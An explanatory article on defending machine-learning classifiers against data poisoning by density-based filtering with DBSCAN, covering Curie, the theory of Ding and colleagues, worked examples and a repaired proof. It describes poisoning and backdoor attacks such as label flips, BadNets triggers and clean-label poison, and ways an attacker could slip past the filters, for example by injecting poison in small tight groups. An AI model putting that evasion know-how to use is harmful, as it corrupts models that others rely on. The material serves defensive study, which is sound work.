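# Removing poisoned training data with DBSCAN: what density-based pruning catches and what it misses

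## Poisoned training data and how DBSCAN sorts points

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model misbehaves. Data sanitization defends against this by removing suspect examples before training the final model. Some sanitization methods rely on density. They represent each training example as a point in space, with similar examples close together, and assume that clean examples form large, dense groups while poisoned ones lie apart, alone or in small groups. They then keep the large groups and discard the remaining points.

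DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) is one way to find dense groups of points. *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise* (Ester, Kriegel and colleagues, 1996) introduced it for tasks such as identifying classes of houses along a river. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) used it to protect a classifier from poisoned data, and *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2020; conference version 2021) developed a theory of when such a filter succeeds.

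### Kinds of poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attack targeted a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Attackers can rarely edit someone else's stored training data, but they can often contribute to it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) gives the example of web repositories and honeypots (decoy computers that attract attacks), which collect malware samples for training and so let malware writers supply some of the data.

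Poisoning attacks differ in the attacker's goal and in what the attacker can change. Some attacks aim to make the model worse at everything, which NIST calls availability poisoning because it can leave the model unusable. One early attack of this kind fed a spam filter spam messages that contained long runs of words from ordinary mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages.

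The simplest way to do such damage is label flipping, which means deliberately putting examples with the wrong class label in the training data. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, but NIST notes that they may need to poison a large percentage of the data this way before overall performance collapses.

Other attackers want to change the model's output on a few particular inputs and leave the rest unchanged. In targeted poisoning, the attacker might want the model to misclassify one malicious file. An attacker who controls the labels can do this by flipping a handful of them. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In BadNets, the first backdoor poisoning attack, Gu and colleagues (2017) added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier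 then put any image with the patch into that class.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares label flips with backdoors at several poisoning rates. Ordinary test scores are enough to measure the harm from label flips, but a backdoored model may keep strong accuracy on clean data, so the study also records how often the backdoor works. NIST likewise regards availability attacks, which degrade a model's overall performance, as usually detectable from standard performance figures. A backdoor may not show up in those figures, which is one reason to inspect the training data itself.

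Label flips and BadNets leave wrong labels that a careful reviewer might spot, but clean-label poison has correct labels. It suits attackers who can submit examples but can't control their labels, as when someone uploads a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software assigns the label. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, explains that attackers usually poison images with changes that a human annotator would not notice or would not mind, but that shift the model's internal description of the picture. NIST says that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than other backdoors, though the survey cites a 2023 attack that succeeded at very small poisoning rates. The survey adds that such attacks tend to require heavier optimization or more knowledge of the model.

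### The support vector machine, and what sanitization offers it

The early work on filtering with DBSCAN protected one kind of classifier, the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM separates two classes of points with a boundary, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. It uses the boundary with the widest margin, or empty strip, between the classes. Only the points nearest the boundary determine its position. When the classes overlap, a softer version of the SVM allows some points on the wrong side, with a penalty (the hinge loss) that grows with their distance from the boundary. A mathematical device called a kernel makes curved boundaries possible.

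Because so few points determine the boundary, one well-placed example can move it a long way. To find such an example, Biggio and colleagues copied a training point, flipped its label and trained the SVM with it. They then calculated which small shift in the point's position would most increase the hinge loss on a separate validation set, moved the point that way, updated the SVM, and repeated these steps until the gain became negligible.

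Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0) with 100 training images. A single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with a random label flip, which did much less harm than the finished point. These were illustrative runs on small samples. When they repeated the attack with more points and fresh samples, the error varied widely but climbed steadily with the share of poison. The attacker also knew the whole training set, which they concede is generally unrealistic.

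In those runs, the poisoned images drifted toward the class whose label they carried, which matters for any filter that relies on distance. The lower part of a 7 labeled "1", for example, straightened until it resembled a 1. The procedure moved the images in that direction because the damage was greatest there, although it was not designed to hide them among clean examples.

A defender can change the training algorithm so that odd points have less influence, or clean the data and then train as usual. Ding and colleagues give a reason to prefer cleaning. If the attacker has poisoned z of n points, training an ideal robust SVM would require finding the n − z points that can be separated with the widest margin and ignoring the rest. The number of ways to choose those points grows exponentially. They proved that even a very simple version of the problem is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method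 almost certainly does not exist.

Sanitization avoids that search by assuming, according to NIST, that poisoned samples typically differ from samples the attacker does not control. Some early methods looked for this difference in a model's behaviour. One added examples to the training set individually and rejected any that lowered the model's accuracy. DBSCAN needs only a way to measure distances between examples, not a trained model.

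### How DBSCAN labels points

The user supplies two numbers, a radius (written ε) and a count (minPts), along with a measure of distance. In the original version the program visits points in turn and grows each cluster outward from wherever it finds a dense place. The result is the same, apart from some ties, as that of the following steps:

1. For every point, count the points that lie within the radius, including the point itself.
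2. If the count is at least minPts, label the point a core point.
3. Link every pair of core points that lie within the radius of each other. Core points that these links join, directly or through a chain, belong to the same cluster.
4. If a point is not a core point but lies within the radius of one, label it a border point and add it to that core point's cluster.
5. Label all remaining points noise. They belong to no cluster.

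The neighbourhood of a point p in a dataset D is N(p) = {q ∈ D : dist(p, q) ≤ ε}, and p is a core point if |N(p)| ≥ minPts. A point q is *density-reachable* from p if a chain of points leads from p to q in steps no longer than ε and every point in the chain, except perhaps q, is a core point. Two border points in the same cluster are not density-reachable from each other, because a chain must start at a core point. Ester and colleagues therefore call two points *density-connected* if both are density-reachable from some common point. They define a cluster as a set of points in which every pair is density-connected and which contains every point density-reachable from any of its members.

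DBSCAN treats border points separately because a point at the edge of a cluster has fewer neighbours than a point in the middle. If every member had to meet the same count, the user would have to set minPts low enough to keep the edges, and a threshold that low would not describe the cluster very well, especially in noisy data. The separate treatment creates a small ambiguity. *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* (2025) notes that a border point within the radius of core points from two clusters can go to either. In the original algorithm, it joins whichever cluster the program discovers first.

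DBSCAN does not require clusters to have a particular shape. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives an example in which the points form two rings. The k-means algorithm, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, fails on this data, while DBSCAN recovers both rings perfectly and labels nothing as noise. This flexibility is useful for sanitization because the clean examples of a class may form a long or curved region, and an example can be far from its class average but still have many neighbours. According to the same textbook, DBSCAN does badly when some true clusters are much sparser than others, because it uses one radius for the whole dataset.

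The required count also varies across papers and software. Ester and colleagues require at least minPts points in the neighbourhood, which includes the point itself because its distance from itself is zero. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, also counts the point itself. *Introduction to Computer Vision* requires at least minPts *other* points, and Ding and colleagues require more than minPts points, including the point itself, so both need one more point than the original definition. With minPts set to 3, the 1996 paper requires three points and the 2021 paper requires four.

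### An example on a line

Suppose a single number describes each training example of one class, so the examples lie on a line. Ten clean examples are at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. An attacker adds five examples with the same class label, at 0.42, 2.0, 3.0, 3.05 and 3.1. One third of the data is now poisoned, which is far more than most attackers could achieve, but it keeps the arithmetic short. DBSCAN uses a radius of 0.15 and a minPts of 3, and each point counts itself toward minPts.

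| Position | Source | Points within 0.15 | Label | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.9 | clean | 2 | border | main |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | clean | 3 | core | main |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | clean | 4 | core | main |
| 0.42 | injected | 4 | core | main |
| 2.0 | injected | 1 | noise | none |
| 3.0, 3.05, 3.1 | injected | 3 | core | separate |

The clean points are 0.1 apart, so each lies within the radius of the next and they form one cluster. The injected point at 2.0 has no neighbours and becomes noise. The three injected points near 3 are neighbours of one another, which gives each the required count of 3, so they form a small cluster of their own. The injected point at 0.42 has clean neighbours at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so it joins the clean cluster as a core point.

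A filter that discards only noise points would remove the point at 2.0 but leave the group near 3 in the training set. An attacker who knew the settings could get past this filter by injecting poison in groups of three nearby points. The largest-cluster rule addresses this by keeping only the biggest cluster of a class and discarding the noise points and all other clusters. In the example, it removes both the point at 2.0 and the group near 3.

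Ding and colleagues apply the rule to each class separately and then train an SVM on the two clusters that remain. Working class by class exposes many label flips, because a flipped example that would look ordinary among examples of its true class is often an outlier among those that share its new label.

Researchers usually score such a filter by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the removed points that were poison. Recall is the share of the poison that the filter removed. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

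F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Dropping noise alone removes one point, which is poison, so precision is 1, recall is 1/5 and F1 is 0.33. The largest-cluster rule removes four points, all poison, so precision is 1, recall is 4/5 and F1 is 0.89.

An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing what fraction of the data is poisoned. A filter that deleted all fifteen points would have a recall of 1, a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5, which is higher than the F1 from dropping the noise points. If only 5% of the data were poisoned, deleting everything would give an F1 below 0.1. F1 also doesn't measure harm. It counts every poisoned point equally, although the digit experiments showed that a single point can have a large effect.

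The choice between "at least" and "more than" also changes the outcome here. If a core point needs more than 3 points in its neighbourhood, only the points at 0.3, 0.4, 0.42 and 0.5 are core points. DBSCAN keeps the points at 0.2 and 0.6 as border points. Everything else becomes noise, including five of the ten clean examples, and F1 falls to 0.57. DBSCAN also keeps the poisoned point at 0.42, and without it would find no cluster, because no point on the line would have more than 3 points in its neighbourhood. One extra point will seldom matter this much with larger datasets and larger values of minPts, but it is still worth checking which definition a paper uses before copying its settings.

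The positions don't prove that an attacker placed the point at 2.0. DBSCAN would give the same label to a genuine but unusual example in that position, and three genuine examples of a rare type could easily form the group near 3. Discarding the point and the group makes sense only if clean examples of the class are plentiful and fill one connected region, so that a chain of neighbours almost always links a clean example to the rest. Ding and colleagues start from this assumption, and add that if the attacker can insert only a fixed number of points, the poison becomes relatively sparser as the clean dataset grows.

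The point at 0.42 is a different problem, because more clean data would only give it more neighbors. Keeping it may do no harm, since it is an ordinary example if its position records everything the model will learn from and its label is right for that position. But the position may leave out something that matters, such as a small trigger, or the attacker may have found a spot inside the clean region where one more point still shifts the boundary. To rely on density alone, a defender must assume either that harmful examples cannot get this close to clean ones or that examples this close cannot do much harm.

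## When density is enough to find every poisoned point

Ding and colleagues state in a theorem that the largest cluster DBSCAN finds in a class is exactly the clean data if the poisoned points are separated from the clean ones and several other conditions hold. The number of clean examples needed grows very quickly with the complexity of the data. The published proof has a gap, but a modest change repairs it.

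### Why not train on the poisoned data directly?

The alternative to filtering is to train an SVM that ignores z of its training points, chosen to make the margin as wide as possible. To show how hard choosing those points is, Ding and colleagues studied the simplest version, the one-class SVM, in which one class is a single point at the origin. The task is then to discard z points so that a flat surface, placed as far from the origin as possible, separates the origin from the remaining points.

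They prove that even this version is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into geometry. A 3-SAT puzzle has l true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause contains three variables or their negations, at least one of which must be true. For every variable, the translation places two points on opposite sides of the origin, one for "true" and one for "false". It also adds one extra opposite pair for reference and one point per clause. The solver must discard exactly l + 1 points, one from each pair, because no flat surface can separate the origin from both points in a pair. Discarding these points amounts to choosing a value for every variable. The margin reaches 1/√(l + 1) if those choices satisfy every clause and falls short if they don't. A fast way to find the widest margin would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which is impossible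 unless P = NP.

The shortfall is small. With three variables and the construction's scale factor set to 1, the margin is 0.5 if the choices satisfy every clause and at most 0.495 otherwise. With 99 variables, the difference is about 0.04%. Ding and colleagues write that no fast method can come within any given tolerance of the best margin. Because the difference is so small, their construction rules out only algorithms whose running time grows polynomially with both the number of points and the accuracy demanded. A fast algorithm that always reached 90% of the best margin would not contradict the proof.

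NP-completeness also describes the worst case, and real data may be easier. According to *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024), a linear classifier can be trained in polynomial time despite a constant share of malicious examples if the clean data is dense enough. Dense enough roughly means that a thin slab through a typical example, at any angle, contains a fixed share of the clean data. Density can therefore help robust training as well as filtering. For SVMs with outliers, however, *Sublinear Time Algorithms for Several Geometric Optimization (With Outliers) Problems* (2023) notes that most existing removal methods guarantee only a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves.

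It is also hard to measure how vulnerable a dataset is. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who can only change labels and wants to change how one test point is classified. They proved that finding the dataset's exact robustness to this attack is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers, but they efficiently computed upper and lower bounds on it for many public datasets.

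### Describing the clean region

Ding and colleagues treat the clean examples of one class as random draws from a region of space, Ω, and describe the region and its surroundings with four numbers.

The diameter, Δ, is the largest distance between two places in the region. The separation, δ, is the scale at which the filter works. Every poisoned point must be farther than δ from the region, and the region's boundary must not curve more tightly than a circle of radius δ.

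The unevenness, λ, measures how much the probability of a clean example varies from place to place. For two balls of the same radius, one of which lies wholly inside the region (an "enclosed" ball), λ is the largest possible ratio of the other ball's probability to the enclosed ball's. It equals 1 if the data is uniform over a flat region, and is about 10 or more if one part of the region is ten times as dense as another.

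The last number, ρ, is the doubling dimension, a measure of intrinsic dimension. It is the smallest number such that 2^ρ balls of radius r are enough to cover the data inside any ball of radius 2r. On a straight line, two segments cover a segment twice as long, so ρ is 1. On a flat sheet, covering a disc takes seven discs of half its radius, so ρ is about 2.8, slightly more than the sheet's ordinary dimension of 2. Because ρ depends on how the data spreads out, a flat sheet of points has the same doubling dimension in a space of 3 coordinates as in a space of 3,000.

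### The two theorems

The sampling theorem gives a number of clean points, n, that is enough to fill the region. Choose a count m and a small slack η below 1/8, and let κ = (1 + η)/(1 − η). Leaving out constant factors, and logarithmic factors in the second expression, n must exceed both of these:

- m · λ · (κΔ/δ)^ρ / (1 − η)
- ρ · λ² · (κΔ/δ)^(2ρ) · (1/η)^(ρ+2)

Then, with constant probability (a fixed chance, such as 95%), every enclosed ball of radius δ contains more than m clean points. Raising that probability adds only a logarithmic factor to the data required.

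The DBSCAN theorem uses this result. If n is large enough and the class contains fewer poisoned points than clean ones, DBSCAN with radius δ and minPts m returns exactly the clean set as the mixture's largest cluster. All the poisoned points are either noise or in smaller clusters. The theorem also holds for DBSCAN's original, slightly looser definition of a core point.

If every poisoned point is farther than δ from the clean region, it is also farther than δ from every clean point, so DBSCAN with radius δ can never put a poisoned point and a clean point in the same cluster, however few clean points there are. A large enough sample keeps the clean points together in one cluster. With too little data, the clean set breaks into pieces, and keeping only the largest cluster discards all but one of them. The filter would still remove every poisoned point as long as the largest clean piece outnumbered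 the largest poisoned cluster, but it would also remove good data.

### Why enough data fills every ball

The argument for the sampling theorem starts by covering the region with small balls. By the definition of doubling dimension, each halving of the balls' diameter multiplies the number needed by at most 2^ρ, so about (Δ/δ)^ρ balls of radius δ cover the region. At least one of them must hold at least the average share of the probability, (δ/Δ)^ρ, and every enclosed ball of the same size holds at least 1/λ of that. With n draws, the expected number of points in any enclosed ball is therefore at least (n/λ)(δ/Δ)^ρ. Requiring this to exceed m gives the smaller of the two expressions, apart from the slack.

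An expected count isn't enough, because the theorem covers every enclosed ball at once and there are infinitely many. The usual tool is the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which balls can pick out every possible subset. If it is low, a moderate sample represents all balls accurately. But it is high for ordinary balls in a space with many features, so using it directly would make the required sample size depend on the number of features.

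Ding and colleagues avoid this with a result from *ε-Coresets for Clustering (with Outliers) in Doubling Metrics* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2018). If every distance is allowed to change by a small proportion η, doubling dimension limits the complexity of the balls to roughly (1/η)^ρ, which explains the powers of 1/η in the larger expression. Without that allowance, neither doubling dimension nor VC dimension limits the other in general. Huang and colleagues give the example of a star-shaped network, whose doubling dimension grows with the number of its arms while the complexity of its balls stays constant. They also construct a space with low doubling dimension and unlimited ball complexity.

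The exponent 2ρ comes instead from the step of the proof showing that no ball is nearly empty. This step requires estimating each ball's share of the data to within an error smaller than the share itself, which may be only (δ/Δ)^ρ/λ. The required sample size grows with one over the square of the error.

### How quickly the requirement grows

Suppose m is 5, the diameter is ten times the separation, and the clean data is perfectly even, so λ is 1. The table gives the smaller expression as m(Δ/δ)^ρ, without the slack, and the larger one with η at its limit of 1/8, the most favourable choice. Both columns omit the unspecified constants.

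| Doubling dimension ρ | Smaller expression | Larger expression |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | about 2 × 10^8 |
| 5 | 500,000 | about 10^18 |
| 10 | 5 × 10^10 | about 10^34 |

Uneven data needs more, since a λ of 10 makes the smaller expression ten times as large and the larger one a hundred times as large.

The number of features appears nowhere in these formulas. To see why, copy every feature a hundred times. Every distance becomes ten times as long, including both Δ and δ, so their ratio stays the same, as does the number of half-size balls that cover a larger one. The filter has no more space to fill than before. (A hundred new features containing independent noise would be another matter, since the data would then vary in new directions.)

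Earlier, Steinhardt and colleagues (2017) found that high dimension gives attackers more room to evade filters that discard points outside a sphere or slab. Ding and colleagues argue that the intrinsic dimension is responsible. Jiang (2017), in *Density Level Set Estimation on Manifolds with DBSCAN*, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary clustering, with no attacker. He studied how accurately DBSCAN recovers the dense regions of the distribution that a random sample came from. If the density falls off steadily at a region's edge, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data when the points lie on a two-dimensional surface, whatever the number of features, and about 5 × 10^30 times as much when they fill a hundred dimensions.

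Real data can have a low intrinsic dimension relative to its number of features and still be too complex for the guarantee. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43, although each image consists of 150,528 numbers. The estimate is based on distances between nearest neighbours, so it isn't exactly a doubling dimension, but putting 26 into the smaller expression gives 5 × 10^26 images when Δ/δ is 10. Even if the poison were half a diameter away from the clean region, the expression would still give about 336 million images.

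### What more data gives the defender

The formulas also show why a fixed number of poisoned points is easier to isolate in a larger dataset. With more clean points, the defender can use a smaller radius without breaking up the clean cluster, and a smaller radius excludes poison that lies closer to the clean region. The attacker can't move poison closer once it has been inserted. Halving the radius takes 4 times as much data when ρ is 2 and 1,024 times as much when ρ is 10, according to the smaller expression.

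Ding and colleagues also express this relationship as a poisoned fraction. Suppose an attacker can insert 50 points. In the example above, with only the smaller expression, the guarantee begins at 500 clean points when ρ is 2, so the poison can be as much as 10% of the clean data. The same 50 points can be no more than 0.01% when ρ is 5, and no more than one part in a billion when ρ is 10. Above these fractions, the theorem no longer applies, though the filter may still work. Ding and colleagues say the bound is probably "overly conservative", since a good classifier doesn't require perfect sanitization, and their filter did well in experiments at higher fractions.

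Larger datasets also take longer to filter, and in the worst case DBSCAN's running time grows with the square of the number of points. *Towards Metric DBSCAN* (Mo, Song and Ding, 2024) reduces this to linear growth for data of low intrinsic dimension. The first stage of its method makes at most about (Δ/r)^ρ passes over the data, where r is a chosen radius, plus one pass for each outlier, so a high intrinsic dimension also makes filtering slow. Only the core and border points need a low dimension, so the method suits data poisoning, where the defender can't control where the attacker puts the outliers.

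### What each assumption does

- The clean points are independent random draws from the region. Without this, a large dataset may cover very little of it. Ten thousand near-copies of the same fifty examples fill no more space than the fifty did.
- The clean examples of each class occupy one connected region. If a class has two regions more than δ apart, DBSCAN puts them in different clusters and the filter discards the smaller one.
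- The region has a smooth boundary, so that an enclosed ball can reach every part of it. A long thin spike would leave clean points where no such ball fits, and the sampling theorem would say nothing about how many neighbours they have.
- Every poisoned point is farther than δ from the region. A single exception can matter a great deal, because one poisoned core point that is close enough to a clean core point joins the clean cluster and brings with it any poisoned points linked to it.
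- There are fewer poisoned points than clean ones, so that no poisoned cluster can be the largest.

The last condition applies to each class separately when the filter runs class by class. In a dataset with ten classes of 1,000 clean examples each, an attacker who adds 1,001 tightly grouped points to one class poisons only about 9% of all the data. But those points are now the largest cluster in that class, so the filter would keep them and discard every clean example in the class.

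For flipped labels, Ding and colleagues justify the distance assumption with the SVM's margin. If a wide margin separates the two classes, a point with a flipped label is at least the margin's width from the region of its new class. The margin gives no such guarantee if the classes overlap, or if the attacker designs points to lie near the class whose label they carry, as in the digit experiments of Biggio and colleagues.

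### A gap in the proof, and a repair

Ding and colleagues give a short proof of the DBSCAN theorem. Every clean point is the centre of an enclosed ball of radius δ or lies inside one, and each of these balls contains more than m points. They conclude that every clean point is a core or border point, and that all the clean points form one cluster because the region is connected. Two small examples show that neither conclusion follows from the number of points in the balls alone. The examples and the repair below are not in their paper.

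Let the clean region be the interval from 0 to 10, with a radius of 1. Put one clean point at 0 and pack the others densely from 1.01 to 10. Any ball enclosed in this region is a stretch of length 2, and every such stretch contains many points. The stretch from 0 to 2, for instance, contains the point at 0 and all the points from 1.01 to 2. But DBSCAN labels the point at 0 as noise because its nearest neighbour is 1.01 away. The published proof implies that this point is at least a border point because it lies in a ball that contains many points. But a border point must be within distance 1 of a core point, which has to be a data point, and there is no data point at the ball's centre, position 1.

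The connectedness step fails in a similar way. Suppose the interval and radius are the same, m is 5, and tight groups of six clean points lie at 0.5, 2, 3.5, 5, 6.5, 8 and 9.5. Every stretch of length 2 inside the interval contains at least one complete group, so every enclosed ball has more than five points. But neighbouring groups are about 1.5 apart, so DBSCAN finds seven clusters. The largest-cluster rule keeps six points and discards the other 36.

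Neither arrangement is likely in a large random sample, so these examples leave open whether the theorem itself is true. They show that its proof needs more than full balls of radius δ. Applying the sampling theorem at a quarter of the radius supplies what is missing:

1. With enough data, every enclosed ball of radius δ/4 contains more than m clean points.
2. Every place in the region lies inside such a ball, and the whole ball is within δ/2 of that place. So there are more than m clean points within δ/2 of any place in the region, and in particular of any clean point. Every clean point is therefore a core point.
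3. Draw a ball of radius δ/2 around each clean point. Together these balls cover the region. Since the region is in one piece, the balls can't fall into two groups that don't touch.
4. If two of these balls touch, their centres are at most δ apart, so DBSCAN links them. All the clean points therefore belong to one cluster.

Replacing δ with δ/4 multiplies the smaller expression by 4^ρ and the larger one by 16^ρ. In the earlier example, the smaller expression rises from 500 to 8,000 when ρ is 2, and from 5 × 10^10 to about 5 × 10^16 when ρ is 10.

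Step 2 also needs a slightly stronger assumption about the boundary than a limit on its curvature. Suppose the region is shaped like a dumbbell, with two wide parts joined by a long, very narrow neck. The walls of the neck may be almost straight, which satisfies the curvature limit, but too close together for a ball of radius δ/4 to fit between them. Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold*, study the reach of a shape, which is the largest distance within which every point of space has a single nearest point on the shape. Tight curves and narrow bottlenecks both make the reach small. Requiring the boundary to have a reach of at least δ therefore guarantees that the small balls fit everywhere.

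### A direct calculation for a simple region

The larger expression comes from the method of proof, and a more direct argument can avoid it. *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples* (Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger, 2004) addresses a similar problem, recovering the shape of a surface from random points. It covers the surface with finitely many small balls and adds up the probabilities that each ball is empty. The amount of data required then grows with one over the probability that a random point lands in a given ball, times a logarithm, with no squared term.

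The same idea gives concrete numbers for DBSCAN when the clean examples are spread evenly over a square whose diagonal is ten times δ. If the square is divided into a 16-by-16 grid, any two points in the same cell, or in cells that share a side, are less than δ apart. If every cell contains at least six points, every clean point has more than five points in its neighbourhood and a chain of neighbours connects the whole square. With 4,800 clean points, a cell contains about 19 on average, and the chance that any of the 256 cells has fewer than six is under 5%. This argument works even though the square has sharp corners, which the smooth-boundary assumption excludes. By comparison, the larger expression, before the repair, gave about 200 million for a doubling dimension of 2.

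In more dimensions the saving over the larger expression is even greater, but the requirement still grows exponentially. With the same ratio of diameter to separation, the calculation gives about 10 million clean points for a five-dimensional cube and about 2.6 trillion for a ten-dimensional cube.

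## The space in which distances are measured

DBSCAN works on a list of numbers for each example, called its representation, so whether a point looks isolated depends on what those numbers record. Suppose an attacker takes a picture of a 7 and labels it "1". If the numbers record only the pixels, the picture lies among the other 7s and has plenty of neighbours. If they also record the label, it stands apart, because the pictures that resemble it have a different label.

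### Curie: adding the label as a coordinate

Laishram and Phoha ran into this problem when they applied DBSCAN to handwritten digits poisoned with the attack of Biggio and colleagues. DBSCAN found some outliers among the image features, but they were not the poisoned images. Their filter, Curie, therefore uses DBSCAN only to group similar examples, and then looks for examples whose labels disagree with the rest of their group:

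1. Reduce the number of features with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data varies most.
2. Run DBSCAN on the reduced features of both classes together, without the labels.
3. Give each example an extra coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a chosen weight, ω, for the other.
4. For each example, average the squared distance to the members of its cluster, including the extra coordinate. (The published pseudocode uses ten randomly chosen members.)
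5. Convert these averages to z-scores, which give the number of standard deviations above or below the mean.
6. Remove every example whose z-score exceeds a threshold, θ.

In a simple case with one feature, ten clean examples of the same class lie at the integers from 0 to 9, and DBSCAN has put them in one cluster with a flipped example at 4.5. The threshold is 1.645, the value Laishram and Phoha used when they tested different weights.

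| Example | Average, ω = 1 | z-score, ω = 1 | Average, ω = 10 | z-score, ω = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, at 0 or 9 | 30.6 | 1.75 | 40.5 | 0.24 |
| Clean, at 4 or 5 | 8.6 | −1.01 | 18.5 | −0.66 |
| Flipped, at 4.5 | 9.3 | −0.93 | 108.3 | 3.01 |

The flipped example is in the middle of the cluster, so without the label its average squared distance from the other examples would be only 8.25. The label coordinate adds ω² to that average, but only ω²/10 to each clean example's average. With ω = 10, Curie removes only the flipped example. With ω = 1, it keeps the flipped example and removes the two clean ones at the ends.

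The method works only if one class dominates each cluster. If DBSCAN merged two equally large classes into one cluster, the label coordinate would add about ω²/2 to every point's average and would not help distinguish poisoned points from clean ones. The threshold also limits how much Curie can remove. It is set 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and at most 27% of any set of scores can lie above that point. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 5% would exceed the threshold even with no poison in the data.

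### How well Curie worked

Laishram and Phoha tested Curie with a linear SVM on 2,500 images of handwritten 0s and 1s from MNIST. The poisoned fraction in this table is a share of the clean data. The attacker wanted to increase the false positive rate, which is the share of the negative class that the SVM assigned to the positive class.

| Poisoned fraction | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, Curie | False positives, no filter | False positives, Curie |
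|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| 1% | 0.958 | 0.991 | 0.085 | 0.018 |
| 3% | 0.934 | 0.991 | 0.128 | 0.017 |
| 5% | 0.851 | 0.990 | 0.221 | 0.019 |

Curie kept accuracy almost constant and did little harm when there was no poison. But 0s and 1s are among the easiest digits to tell apart, and the paper compared Curie only with using no filter. The paper also doesn't say whether the test images included poisoned ones. If they did, even a perfect classifier would have scored only about 0.95 on the unfiltered data at the highest poisoned fraction, which could explain part, but not all, of the drop to 0.851.

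In a test with three digits (0, 1 and 2) and 4,500 clean images, Curie used two label coordinates instead of one. At a poisoned fraction of 2.8%, it raised accuracy from 0.918 to 0.961, a smaller recovery than in the two-digit test. Accuracy on the clean data was 0.978.

The choice of weight mattered at the extremes. With 2% poison and two digits, accuracy was 0.948 at a weight of 1, 0.990 at 100, 0.992 from 1,000 to 5,000, and 0.917 at 10,000. Accuracy without the filter was 0.957, so the filter made it worse at both the lowest and highest weights. Laishram and Phoha conclude that Curie is not very sensitive to the weight, which is fair for the middle of this range. A good weight also depends on the units of the features. These pixels ran from 0 to 255, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 would make the equivalent weight 255 times smaller.

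The paper gives two formulas for the smallest suitable weight. In the main text it is

ω² ≥ (θ² − 1) × D / (1 − ρ),

where D is the largest average squared distance within any cluster and ρ is the expected poisoned fraction. The appendix ends with θ − 1 in place of θ² − 1, and its derivation supports that version. But the derivation treats θ as the factor by which the label must increase a poisoned point's average distance, while the filter uses θ as a cutoff for z-scores. In the one-feature example, the appendix's formula gives a minimum weight of about 3.4, at which Curie still removes the two clean end points and keeps the flipped one. The main text's formula gives about 5.6, which is just enough to catch it.

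### Clustering each class separately

Ding and colleagues run DBSCAN on each class separately. This is equivalent to adding the label as a coordinate with a weight larger than the radius, so that examples with different labels are never neighbours. Clustering each class separately removes the need to tune the weight, but each class must have enough examples to be dense by itself.

The two methods catch a group of similar flipped examples in different ways. If an attacker labels twenty similar 7s as "1", clustering the "1" class separately may put them in a small cluster of their own, which the largest-cluster rule discards. Curie would put them in the same cluster as the clean 7s, where their labels are in the minority.

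The label doesn't help either method if the poison is correctly labelled and resembles its class. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, however, some clean-label attacks move an image towards another class in a network's internal representation, and a defender who measures distances there can catch some of them by checking whether an example's label matches its neighbours' labels.

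### Why extra features can hide poison

The label is useful because a flipped example differs sharply from its neighbours in that coordinate. Features in which the poison does not differ can make such a difference hard to detect. Suppose the clean data has d independent features, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two clean examples is then 2d on average, with a standard deviation of √(8d). If the poison varies in the same way but is shifted by 10 units in one feature, its average squared distance from a clean example increases by 100.

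With two features, the average squared distance rises from 4 to 104, and the poison is easy to separate. With 10,000 features, it rises from 20,000 to 20,100, with a standard deviation of 283. Without squaring, the averages are 141.4 and 141.8, so a radius large enough to connect the clean examples would also include the poison. The distances between points become nearly equal relative to their size, an effect called distance concentration.

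Extra features help if the poison differs in all of them. A shift of one unit in each of the 10,000 features would raise the average squared distance from 20,000 to 30,000. Herrmann, Kazempour and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning*, likewise conclude that the difficulty of clustering depends mainly on how separable the groups are, rather than on the number of features or how many of them are irrelevant.

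One remedy is to keep only the few features that matter most to a classifier. This removes much of the variation that hides the poison, but the filter cannot detect a trigger in a discarded feature.

### What PCA and UMAP change

PCA preserves large-scale distances well, but rare poison may add too little variance to affect which directions PCA keeps. In the example above, shifting 1% of the data by 10 units raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 2, while shifting 0.1% raises it only to about 1.1. PCA would therefore tend to discard a small, rare trigger if the clean images varied much more in other ways.

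PCA also can't flatten a curved surface without distorting it. UMAP, a nonlinear method, can follow such a surface. It connects each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points in fewer dimensions so that strongly connected ones stay close.

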